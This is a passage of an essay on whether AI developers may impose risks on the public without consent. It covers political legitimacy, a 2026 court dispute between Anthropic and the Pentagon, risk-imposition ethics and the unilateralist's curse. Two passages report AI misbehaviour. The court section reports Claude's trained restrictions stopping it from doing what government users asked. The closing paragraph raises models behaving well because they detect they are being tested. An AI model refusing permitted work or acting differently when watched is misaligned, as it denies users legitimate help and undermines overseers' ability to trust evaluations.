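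Simmons thinks that hardly any existing state has its citizens' genuine consent, so the developer is not unusual in lacking it. In his 1999 article "Justification and Legitimacy", he distinguishes showing that an institution does good from showing that it has a right to rule particular people. A well-run business, for example, may deserve customers without having any right to force someone to be one. Companies mostly defend themselves by arguing that they do good, for example that they are careful or that their models will cure diseases.

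Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that collective decisions must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, because people's interests conflict, everyone is biased towards their own, and honest people disagree about what is fair. In his view, democracy does this by giving everyone an equal say through the vote. An AI company's executives give the public no vote. One objection is that this argument would also count against phone makers, since nobody votes on the design of a new phone. A defender of Christiano can reply that phone makers act within laws made by elected legislatures, which knowingly leave the design to them. This reply works less well for frontier models, since Congress is still debating whether anyone should be able to block them.

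Because the whole world cannot vote on equal terms, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more modest standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). Such a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, do better than feasible alternatives, and act in line with its stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough reliable information to challenge what it does. An AI company is not an international institution, but its decisions can have equally wide effects. A careful company might do fairly well at avoiding injustice and providing benefits. It does worse on information, because it largely chooses what to publish, and it has nothing like the consent of democratic states.

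Philip Pettit's account of freedom is the hardest for a well-behaved company to satisfy. *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, good decisions, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, do not make a company's power legitimate, because the company could have decided otherwise and the public could not have stopped it.

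Rost applies this test to the voluntary safety commitments of the leading AI companies and concludes that they amount to domination in "Pettit's precise sense". Rost rates the commitments as failing four of six measures, including legitimacy and accountability. These are one person's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and they understate how much influence the US government has since gained over releases. But Pettit wants the people affected to be able to contest a decision, and a government veto lets them do that only if they have some control over the government.

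### A government that gets there first

Many people would rather trust an elected government than a company. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state has a kind of legitimacy that companies lack, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has long thought it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence.

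This is right for the state's own citizens. If the United States built a dangerous model, Americans who objected could vote against the government or sue it. People in India would face the same risk but could do neither. For them, an American official who decides alone is little better than an American executive who does, and on Pettit's account may be worse, because a government also commands an army. Buchanan and Keohane would look for the agreement of other democracies. Britain's veto over the use of the atomic bomb was a very limited version of this, because only one ally held it and the public did not know about it.

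Governments accept some limits on the risks they impose on foreigners, although they often impose such risks without giving them a vote, for example by building nuclear power stations near borders. In the 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington state. An international tribunal made Canada pay and ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. This protection falls well short of a right to decide and mostly helps after the damage is done, but it does mean that a government may owe foreigners something for what a company does on its soil.

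### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government fought openly over who decides how the government may use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

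At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

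Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the courts ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin wrote that the department could choose any vendor but could not impose such sweeping penalties. She also found that the disputed restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

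On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stresses that Anthropic also trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin took a milder view of the refusals, noting that in the incident the government kept citing, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

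Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

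The government's best argument is that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and that a vendor able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The argument seems right about who commands the army, but it does not follow that the army may punish a company for declining to sell. A government that distrusts a model can choose not to buy it, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar said in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

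Being first matters because a company with the only model capable of a task has more power over its customers than one with several competitors. If the department could get something as good as Claude elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal left the decision about autonomous weapons with the department, but if Claude was irreplaceable, the refusal partly determined what the armed forces could do. Hegseth seems to have taken both positions. He said that he had plenty of other vendors, but he also threatened to use a law meant for essential supplies. Lin pointed out that using that law would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet within days Hegseth declared the company a threat to it.

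The dispute was also rather narrow. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and its policy for the department already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. People in other countries had an interest in the outcome, but neither side represented them.

### Refusing and releasing

As the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggested, refusing to release a technology normally takes less authority than releasing it, because only a release can expose customers and bystanders to a new danger. A developer needs some right to act for other people before it accepts a risk on their behalf, but it doesn't need that right to leave them alone. A refusal is also easier to reverse, since a company can withhold a model today and release it next year.

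The same reasoning applies to governments. If the United States blocks a release by an American company, it exercises authority over a company in its jurisdiction. If it approves the release, it accepts a risk on behalf of people in India, who never asked it to. A national government can therefore legitimately block the release of a dangerous model even if its approval would not be enough to make the release legitimate.

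But withholding a technology can also be a way of exercising power. A company that kept its frontier models for internal use, as some insiders have proposed, would still be using the technology and gaining whatever advantage it brings, while outsiders remained exposed to accidents. A company can also withhold selectively, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That was probably better than giving the model to everyone, but Anthropic was still deciding whom to protect first.

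A refusal also needs more justification when people badly need what the company has. If a company had the only vaccine in an epidemic, it could hardly defend withholding it by saying that no one was worse off than before. Frontier models are not yet in that position, though a model that could reliably find treatments for cancer might be. Even then, it would matter whether others could build their own. A company that keeps a model to itself but leaves its rivals alone has less power than one that uses its lead to stop them from building theirs.

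Handing out vetoes freely doesn't solve the problem either. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any single deputy could end a session and cancel everything passed in it. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do this, and by the eighteenth century the parliament could barely function. Someone who can block everybody else's decisions has power over them, and needs some authority to use it.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

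Until someone outside the company has the power to decide, it matters who holds that power inside it. Anthropic described its arrangements to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

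This structure addresses the serious worry that investors will push a company to release a model too early. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the directors the trust elects owe their seats to people with no direct financial stake. Those directors could in principle replace a chief executive who ignored a danger. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the same arrangement concentrates authority over safety and access in a small group.

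The trust's power can also be smaller in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the board in early October. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

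Even a full board of conscientious directors would answer only to people inside the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct as well as those of its shareholders. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and only if they hold enough stock, which in a listed company can mean shares worth $2 million. The duty would cover someone in India who lost their savings to an AI-assisted attack, but that person could not sue the directors for breaching it.

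## May a developer put people at risk without their consent?

Someone in India who lost their savings to an AI-assisted attack would have a complaint against the developer, even if no court would hear it, because nobody had asked them to accept the risk. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing people to a chance of harm they did not choose. Always requiring consent would rule out everyday activities such as driving to work, as well as the release of frontier models.

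In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate the victim's rights. Suppose people's right not to be killed includes a right against any action that might kill them. Then any pedestrian could forbid driving through their town, because it slightly raises their chance of dying. Hansson (2004) concludes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that such a strict right would make human society impossible.

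One solution is to ignore chances of harm below some limit, but Nozick pointed out that traditional theories of rights make no such exception for small harms. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is unclear why imposing a tiny chance of death would not violate the victim's. A limit also gives odd results when people act repeatedly, since two actions can each carry a risk just below the limit but together exceed it.

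Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the trouble lies in how people think about risk, and that one can ask how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. When a careful driver hits someone, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure, but a death in Russian roulette needs no special explanation. On this view it might matter a great deal that a company's own testers had found a model hard to control, because the model's escape would then need no special explanation either.

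### Adding up the expected harm

Professional risk analysts usually rely on expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and accept a risk if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Hansson shows why this often works. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, there are enough accidents for chance variations to even out, so making belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year. But this reasoning does not apply to a nuclear war or anything else that could end human life, because there would be no long run in which to make up the loss.

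Expected value also ignores who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, so the calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because it would be unfair to make one person bear nearly all the danger. By the same calculation, an AI company could endanger people who gain nothing from its model, provided its customers gained enough.

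### A fair exchange of risks

In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks what could override it. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car. But the pedestrian may also want to drive, and people can exchange different kinds of risk too. Someone might live beside a factory whose products they never use, while using products from a distant factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Both people may be better off than if each could close the factory near their home.

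A social arrangement that leaves people better off could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore proposes that people may be put at risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Under this rule, a company would have to justify the risk to each person exposed to it, and large profits elsewhere would not be enough.

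A developer might reply that AI belongs to such a system, because people who accept some danger from its models also get better medicine and cheaper software. That seems reasonable for minor risks but less plausible for catastrophic ones, because a farmer who never uses AI would die in the same disaster as the company's shareholders but receive much less of the benefit. The risk is also less mutual than in driving, where people endanger one another, because only a few companies can build frontier models. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair share, so a developer that applied it to itself could easily conclude that its terms were fair.

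### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon offered a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an action is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Individuals' objections are compared one by one and not added together, so saving one person's life takes priority over sparing any number of people a mild headache.

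Scanlon thought this left room for people to pursue risky projects if they take enough care to protect others, because a stricter rule would constrain everyone's life too much. *Risks and impositions*, a post on an online philosophy forum, objects that a majority could use this reasoning to force a random person into an unsafe Moon rocket. That seems to misread Scanlon, who was discussing people injured despite precautions, whereas the rocket's planners would be using an unwilling person as crew. But the distinction is hard to draw. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualism may be able to explain why people could accept the risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly, but finds "directly" hard to define.

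Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by the losses that result. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine will save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

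If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the risky one 9.99. Frick judges by prospects, so he chooses the risky vaccine, which gives every child the better prospect. Someone who judges by losses would choose the safe vaccine, because at least one child will almost certainly die if the risky one is used, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon first judged by losses but later changed his position and credited Frick.

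Rüger thinks this was a mistake. Suppose another vaccine cures everyone except 1,000 children with a particular gene, who will die. If doctors know which children have the gene, Frick's view forbids the vaccine, because those children have no chance of survival. But if the doctors' computer fails and they lose the names, each child's chance of survival is again 99.9% as far as anyone knows, and Frick's view permits the vaccine. It is hard to see why losing the names should make the vaccine permissible.

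James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, points out that judging by losses makes most public policy hard to justify, because somebody is usually harmed. James recommends judging by prospects, which avoids this problem, and argues that it differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though the two can look alike. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that any workable rule for everyday risks must let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious risk to one, which contractualists wanted to avoid. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

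For AI, the dispute matters most when a few unidentified people will probably die. If a model slightly improved everyone's prospects but would almost certainly help someone disable a hospital, contractualists who judge by prospects might permit its release, while those who judge by losses probably would not. The dispute matters less for extinction, because everyone would be a victim. Contractualists must then ask how large a chance of death each person could reasonably refuse, and the people with the strongest grounds for refusing would probably be those with little to gain and many years to lose, such as healthy children.

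### Why informed consent does not scale

Under the rule of informed consent, a surgeon may not operate without the patient's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that this rule holds even when many expert doctors disagree with the patient. The rule works because a refusal mainly affects the patient. But if one person refused to accept the risk from a frontier model, the developer could respect that refusal only by withholding the model from everyone.

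Hansson warns that if everyone could block everyone else, the result would be "a society of stalemates". A company could instead consult the public and then overrule anyone who objected, but this would not be informed consent, because the objectors could not opt out. In practice, the company also cannot list everyone its model might harm, or properly inform people about dangers it does not itself understand. Asking for consent after building the model is also too late for people who would have preferred the company not to build it.

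Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* describes similar obstacles to getting everyone's explicit consent to a project that would alter the climate, including that some of the people affected have not been born. Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. This is much easier to obtain because it doesn't require asking anyone. But it is doubtful that an agreement nobody made can bind anyone, and people disagree too deeply about the good life for one imagined agreement to represent them all. For example, some people would welcome a world in which machines did most of the work, while others would dread it.

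Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that it can be right to override a refusal of solar geoengineering. If they are right, a real refusal still counts against going ahead, but someone has to decide when other reasons outweigh it.

### Häggström's taxi

Häggström begins with a case where asking for consent is easy. A taxi carrying you and two family members reaches a bridge that has started to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and the driver should respect that.

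Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He notes that nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, that far more was at stake on both sides, and that Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people concerned. He thinks all three differences increased Altman's duty to hold back.

This argument seems right about consent, and partly right about the unknown probability. Hansson describes someone who has checked a revolver and is sure it is empty, but would still object if somebody pointed it at their head and asked to pull the trigger. It is reasonable to reopen a question that seemed settled when the stakes rise. But an unknown risk may turn out to be far below 1%, so the taxi example doesn't show how dangerous GPT-5 was.

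Häggström's point about the stakes is weaker, because a larger population multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by nearly five months on average, in return for five minutes. A model that is only somewhat better at writing code might be just as bad a trade if its risk were anywhere near 1%, while one that could cure most cancers might not be. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against releasing an ordinary commercial upgrade than against developing advanced AI at all.

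### Can a democracy consent for everyone?

Häggström accepts that informed consent does not suit decisions of this size, but he thinks companies still need the population's collective consent, given democratically. He argues that even a successful transition to advanced AI would disrupt every part of the labour market, so proceeding without such consent looks like an injustice. Obtaining it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met, although he cited polls suggesting that most people in the West wanted to slow down.

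There is a good case for letting collective consent stand in for individual consent. People live with speed limits and power stations they voted against, and most do not think this violates their rights. They had a say, they share in the benefits, and they can try to change the policy at the next election.

Even if the family in the taxi voted two to one to jump the bridge, the person who voted no would not have consented, though majority rule can sometimes make it fair to overrule that person. Majority rule is easier to defend when voters can correct their mistakes, which nobody could do after a fatal jump or an AI catastrophe. Children, who may have the most to lose, cannot vote, and neither can people in other countries. Elections also combine many issues, so a government that won on taxes could not honestly claim that voters had approved the release of a particular AI model.

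Voters would also depend partly on the developers for information. A vote based on what a company chose to publish would have some of the same defects as a patient's signature on a misleading form. Even so, an informed public decision would be fairer than an executive's, because the people at risk would have some influence over it.

### One in a million and two per cent

Häggström would accept a tiny risk, such as a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a model ends civilisation, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. Everyday acts can have such effects, as when a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

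A chance of one in a million is harder to dismiss. If a release has that chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, although the release would kill either everyone or no one. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and including them raises the figure to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström leaves future generations out because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

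To each individual, however, one in a million is a small risk, roughly that of dying on a drive of a few hundred miles. A contractualist who judges the release by each person's prospects, without adding up their objections, might find that risk easy to justify in exchange for better medicine. Someone who adds up expected deaths would count 8,000, so the two could agree about the probability and still disagree about the release. Contractualism also has trouble explaining why extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it considers only individuals' objections, not the overall value of the outcome.

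The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction from AI that they would accept before wanting to halt its development. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström gives no figure of his own but considers the present risk far too high. He also thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

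A Faust parameter is useful for stating one's own position, but it doesn't entitle anyone to impose that risk on others. Someone who would accept a 2% chance of death in exchange for what AI might bring can accept that risk only for themselves.

### Risk over many releases

Aaronson's 2% figure applied to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving two is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The chance of surviving 35 is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

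This calculation assumes that each release adds an independent 2% risk, which may not be true. If the danger depended mostly on a single unknown fact, such as whether current alignment methods work, surviving the early releases would be evidence that later ones were safer. But later models are more capable, so the danger could grow with each release. The figure of 35 releases therefore illustrates how quickly risk can build up, not when a catastrophe would happen.

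Small risks add up, which makes it hard for any single company to judge its own conduct. James notes that the chance of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to consider, but that a regulator who sees thousands of such trips should consider it. A developer that looks only at its next model is in the driver's position. If several companies each accept a risk that seems tolerable on its own, the public faces a combined risk that none of them chose.

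### Does using AI count as consent?

A company might argue that its customers have already accepted the risk. Wong calls this implied consent, meaning consent inferred from what someone does in a similar situation or buys in a market. This is a better argument than saying the public consents by staying silent, because using a product is at least a choice. It may even be right about risks that fall on the user, such as bad advice, if the company has been honest about them.

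Using AI is weak evidence that someone consents to risks that fall on everyone. Someone who thinks the whole industry is reckless would face almost the same chance of catastrophe if they cancelled their subscription, and they would lose a useful tool. They could sensibly keep using the product and still want the company to stop. People who have never used AI have not given even this weak evidence of consent.

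The risks people accept elsewhere are not much help either. The engineer Chauncey Starr, whose work Wong cites, estimated in 1969 that people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk when they choose it than when others impose it on them. If that is even roughly right, we can infer little from a skier's willingness to risk an avalanche about which risks a company may impose on the same person. Wong adds that implied consent gives power to whoever infers it. Here the company would be inferring the public's consent to its own release.

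### The lives that AI might save

Holding back could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Suppose, for illustration, that it could prevent half of all deaths. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 0.375% chance of killing eight billion people. If we counted only lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expected less from AI, or who gave weight to future generations, would accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction.

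Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people who oppose AI on principle can hardly avoid hypocrisy, since they also endanger others when they drive to work or risk giving somebody the flu. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects every risk imposed without consent, but Hansson's rule can distinguish these everyday risks from the risk of AI. Most people who face danger from traffic also benefit from being able to travel, and no single driver can kill everybody.

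The people AI saved would not be exactly the people it put at risk. A 70-year-old with untreatable cancer might gladly accept a 2% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy toddler might refuse. Researchers who believe a drug will save thousands of lives are still not allowed to test it on someone who has said no. Society cannot give everyone such a veto over AI, so the lives it could save are a serious reason for society to accept some risk. But they do not entitle a developer to decide how much risk everyone must take, especially when it would profit from a generous estimate of the benefits.

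## Why do well-meaning parties who act on their own judgement act too often?

A developer with nothing to gain from a project can still overestimate its benefits. Everyone who judges a risky project makes mistakes, and when several parties could each carry it out alone, one who is too optimistic is enough for it to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains this problem, the unilateralist's curse, with a simple mathematical model. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

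### How the mistakes add up

In the model, N parties each consider the same project. Its true value to everyone, V, may be positive or negative, and nobody knows which. Each party's estimate equals V plus a random error, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The errors are independent, so knowing one party's error doesn't help predict another's. Every party wants what is best for everyone and acts if its own estimate is above zero.

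Suppose the project is harmful and each of N parties independently has probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. All N judge it correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A party then acts only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one party acts is 29% with two parties, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though each party is right 84% of the time.

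If the project is beneficial, extra parties do no harm in this model, because somebody will almost certainly carry it out. Over many projects, the group therefore carries out nearly all the good ones and too many of the bad ones, so its mistakes don't cancel out.

Adding people to a group can improve its decisions if they decide together. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. A majority of the same five parties would wrongly approve the harmful project only 3% of the time. A majority vote depends on the middle estimate, but when each party acts alone, the outcome depends on the highest, which is usually too high.

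### The winner's curse

A similar problem arises in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field and none knows how much oil it holds, the company with the most optimistic estimate will usually win and may well pay too much. A sensible bidder allows for this "winner's curse" by asking what the field is probably worth if every other bidder thought it worth less, and bidding lower.

People are not very good at working out what other people's decisions imply. In an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, people bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepted a bid only if it was high enough, so acceptance was a sign that the object might not be worth much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares their bids with those of a fully rational bidder. In one version, ignoring what acceptance implied would lead people to bid too much, and the average bid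 was 3.78 instead of about 3.00. In another, it would lead them to bid too little, and the average was 0.74 instead of about 1.00. Where it should have made no difference, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. This suggests that people bid wrongly because they failed to consider what acceptance implied, and not just because they were eager to buy.

These people were bidding for themselves rather than deciding for the common good, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the unilateralist's curse. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a company's executives would correct for the curse unless somebody pointed it out to them.

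### When any party can block

When every party has to agree, the same mathematics means that they act too rarely. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed dead. If a project's true value is +1 and any of five parties can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so.

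Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as a real example. Any of its five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best for everyone. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

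A company that withholds its own model leaves other companies free to release theirs, so it is not blocking in this sense. But if any government or company could veto any release, the world would probably get too few useful models. That loss might be acceptable when a mistaken release could kill everyone, but not for ordinary products.

### How to correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". If a party is acting for the common good and knows that others could also act or block alone, it should become less willing to do so. Its willingness should fall to the point where the group would no longer act or block too often if everyone did the same. A party can do this in several ways. The table applies the model to five parties who face either a harmful project with a value of −1 or a beneficial one with a value of +1.

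| How the five parties decide | Chance a harmful project goes ahead | Chance a beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One party, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All follow the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any party can block | under 0.1% | 42% |

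Sharing information works best, because the average of five estimates is much more accurate than any one of them. But parties may not know who else can act, and they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Rival companies also have commercial reasons not to show each other their test results. And sharing does not help when the information itself is dangerous, as with the cryptographic weaknesses.

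A party that cannot talk to the others can raise its own threshold for acting. It should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two parties, and 1 when there are four. These thresholds apply when the true values of projects vary around zero as widely as the errors do. With four parties, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that someone carries out the harmful project from about 50% to 9%, while the chance for the beneficial one falls only from 99.9% to 94%.

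Real decisions rarely come with such numbers, and a company may not know how many others could act. The method also depends on the others using it. If one company out of four raises its threshold to 1 and the rest don't, the chance that somebody carries out the harmful project falls only from 50% to about 42%. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Stuart Armstrong. If identical parties share the same goals and all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it. Companies that compete for customers do not share the same goals, so they would still be tempted to depart from it.

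The remaining option is for parties to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If the tallest person able to act always decided for everybody, the chance of a harmful project would fall to 16%, the same as if that person were the only one able to act. Nobody would accept such a rule, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more plausible ones:

- Follow existing laws or customs, if they would prevent the problem when everyone follows them.
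- Hold a majority vote among those able to act, and respect the result.
- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if a majority would probably approve.

The first rule is the easiest to adopt but often fails across borders, because if every company obeys its own country's law, the most permissive country decides. The second resembles the moratorium of 1974, although the biologists reached it by consensus rather than by a vote. The third requires no communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an executive who wants to release a model may sincerely believe that most rivals would too.

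### What if only one party can act?

The first company to build a new kind of model may for a while be the only one able to use it. When N is 1, the formula reduces to p, so the company has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, and under the formula it has no reason to raise its threshold. The first party able to act therefore seems to need not worry about the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a party may be the only one able to act because others judged the project harmful and never developed the ability. Suppose five laboratories could each have built a technology, and each used its own estimate of the technology's value to decide whether to try. If the technology is harmful, with a value of −1, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of them builds it. If it is equally beneficial, with a value of +1, that chance is only about 0.3%, because nearly all of them would have chosen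 to build it. A laboratory that is alone because the other four thought the project harmful therefore has evidence of about 150 to 1 that it has made a mistake.

Most organisations that don't build frontier models lack the money, computer chips or staff, so their absence from the field is little evidence of danger. A leading AI company would learn more from people, perhaps including its own former employees, who could have done the work but refused because of the risk. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the threat of a German atomic bomb and underestimated the chance that the United States would use its own offensively. When people like Rotblat leave, those who remain are on average more enthusiastic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

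The first party is also unlikely to be alone for long. If five parties become able to act one after another, the chance that somebody has carried out the harmful project rises from 16% after the first has decided to 29%, 40%, 50% and 58% as the others decide. Even if the first party refuses, another may go ahead a year later. Similarly, a company that reconsiders releasing a dangerous model every few months, with new tests and new staff, will probably release it eventually if it needs only one favourable verdict.

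Later parties could avoid this by learning from earlier refusals. In the example, a party is 5.3 times as likely to refuse a harmful project as an equally beneficial one, and 5.3 times as likely to approve a beneficial project as a harmful one. So one refusal by an equally competent rival should cancel out a company's own favourable opinion, and a second independent refusal should outweigh it. But this works only if the company hears about the refusals and the reasons for them. If a developer quietly shelves a dangerous model, the next developer learns nothing from that decision and may assume that nobody else was able to build the model.

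### Shared mistakes

We have assumed so far that each party's mistakes are independent, but AI companies read the same research, hire each other's staff and run similar tests. If models behave well in tests because they detect that they are being tested, several companies could make the same mistake at once.

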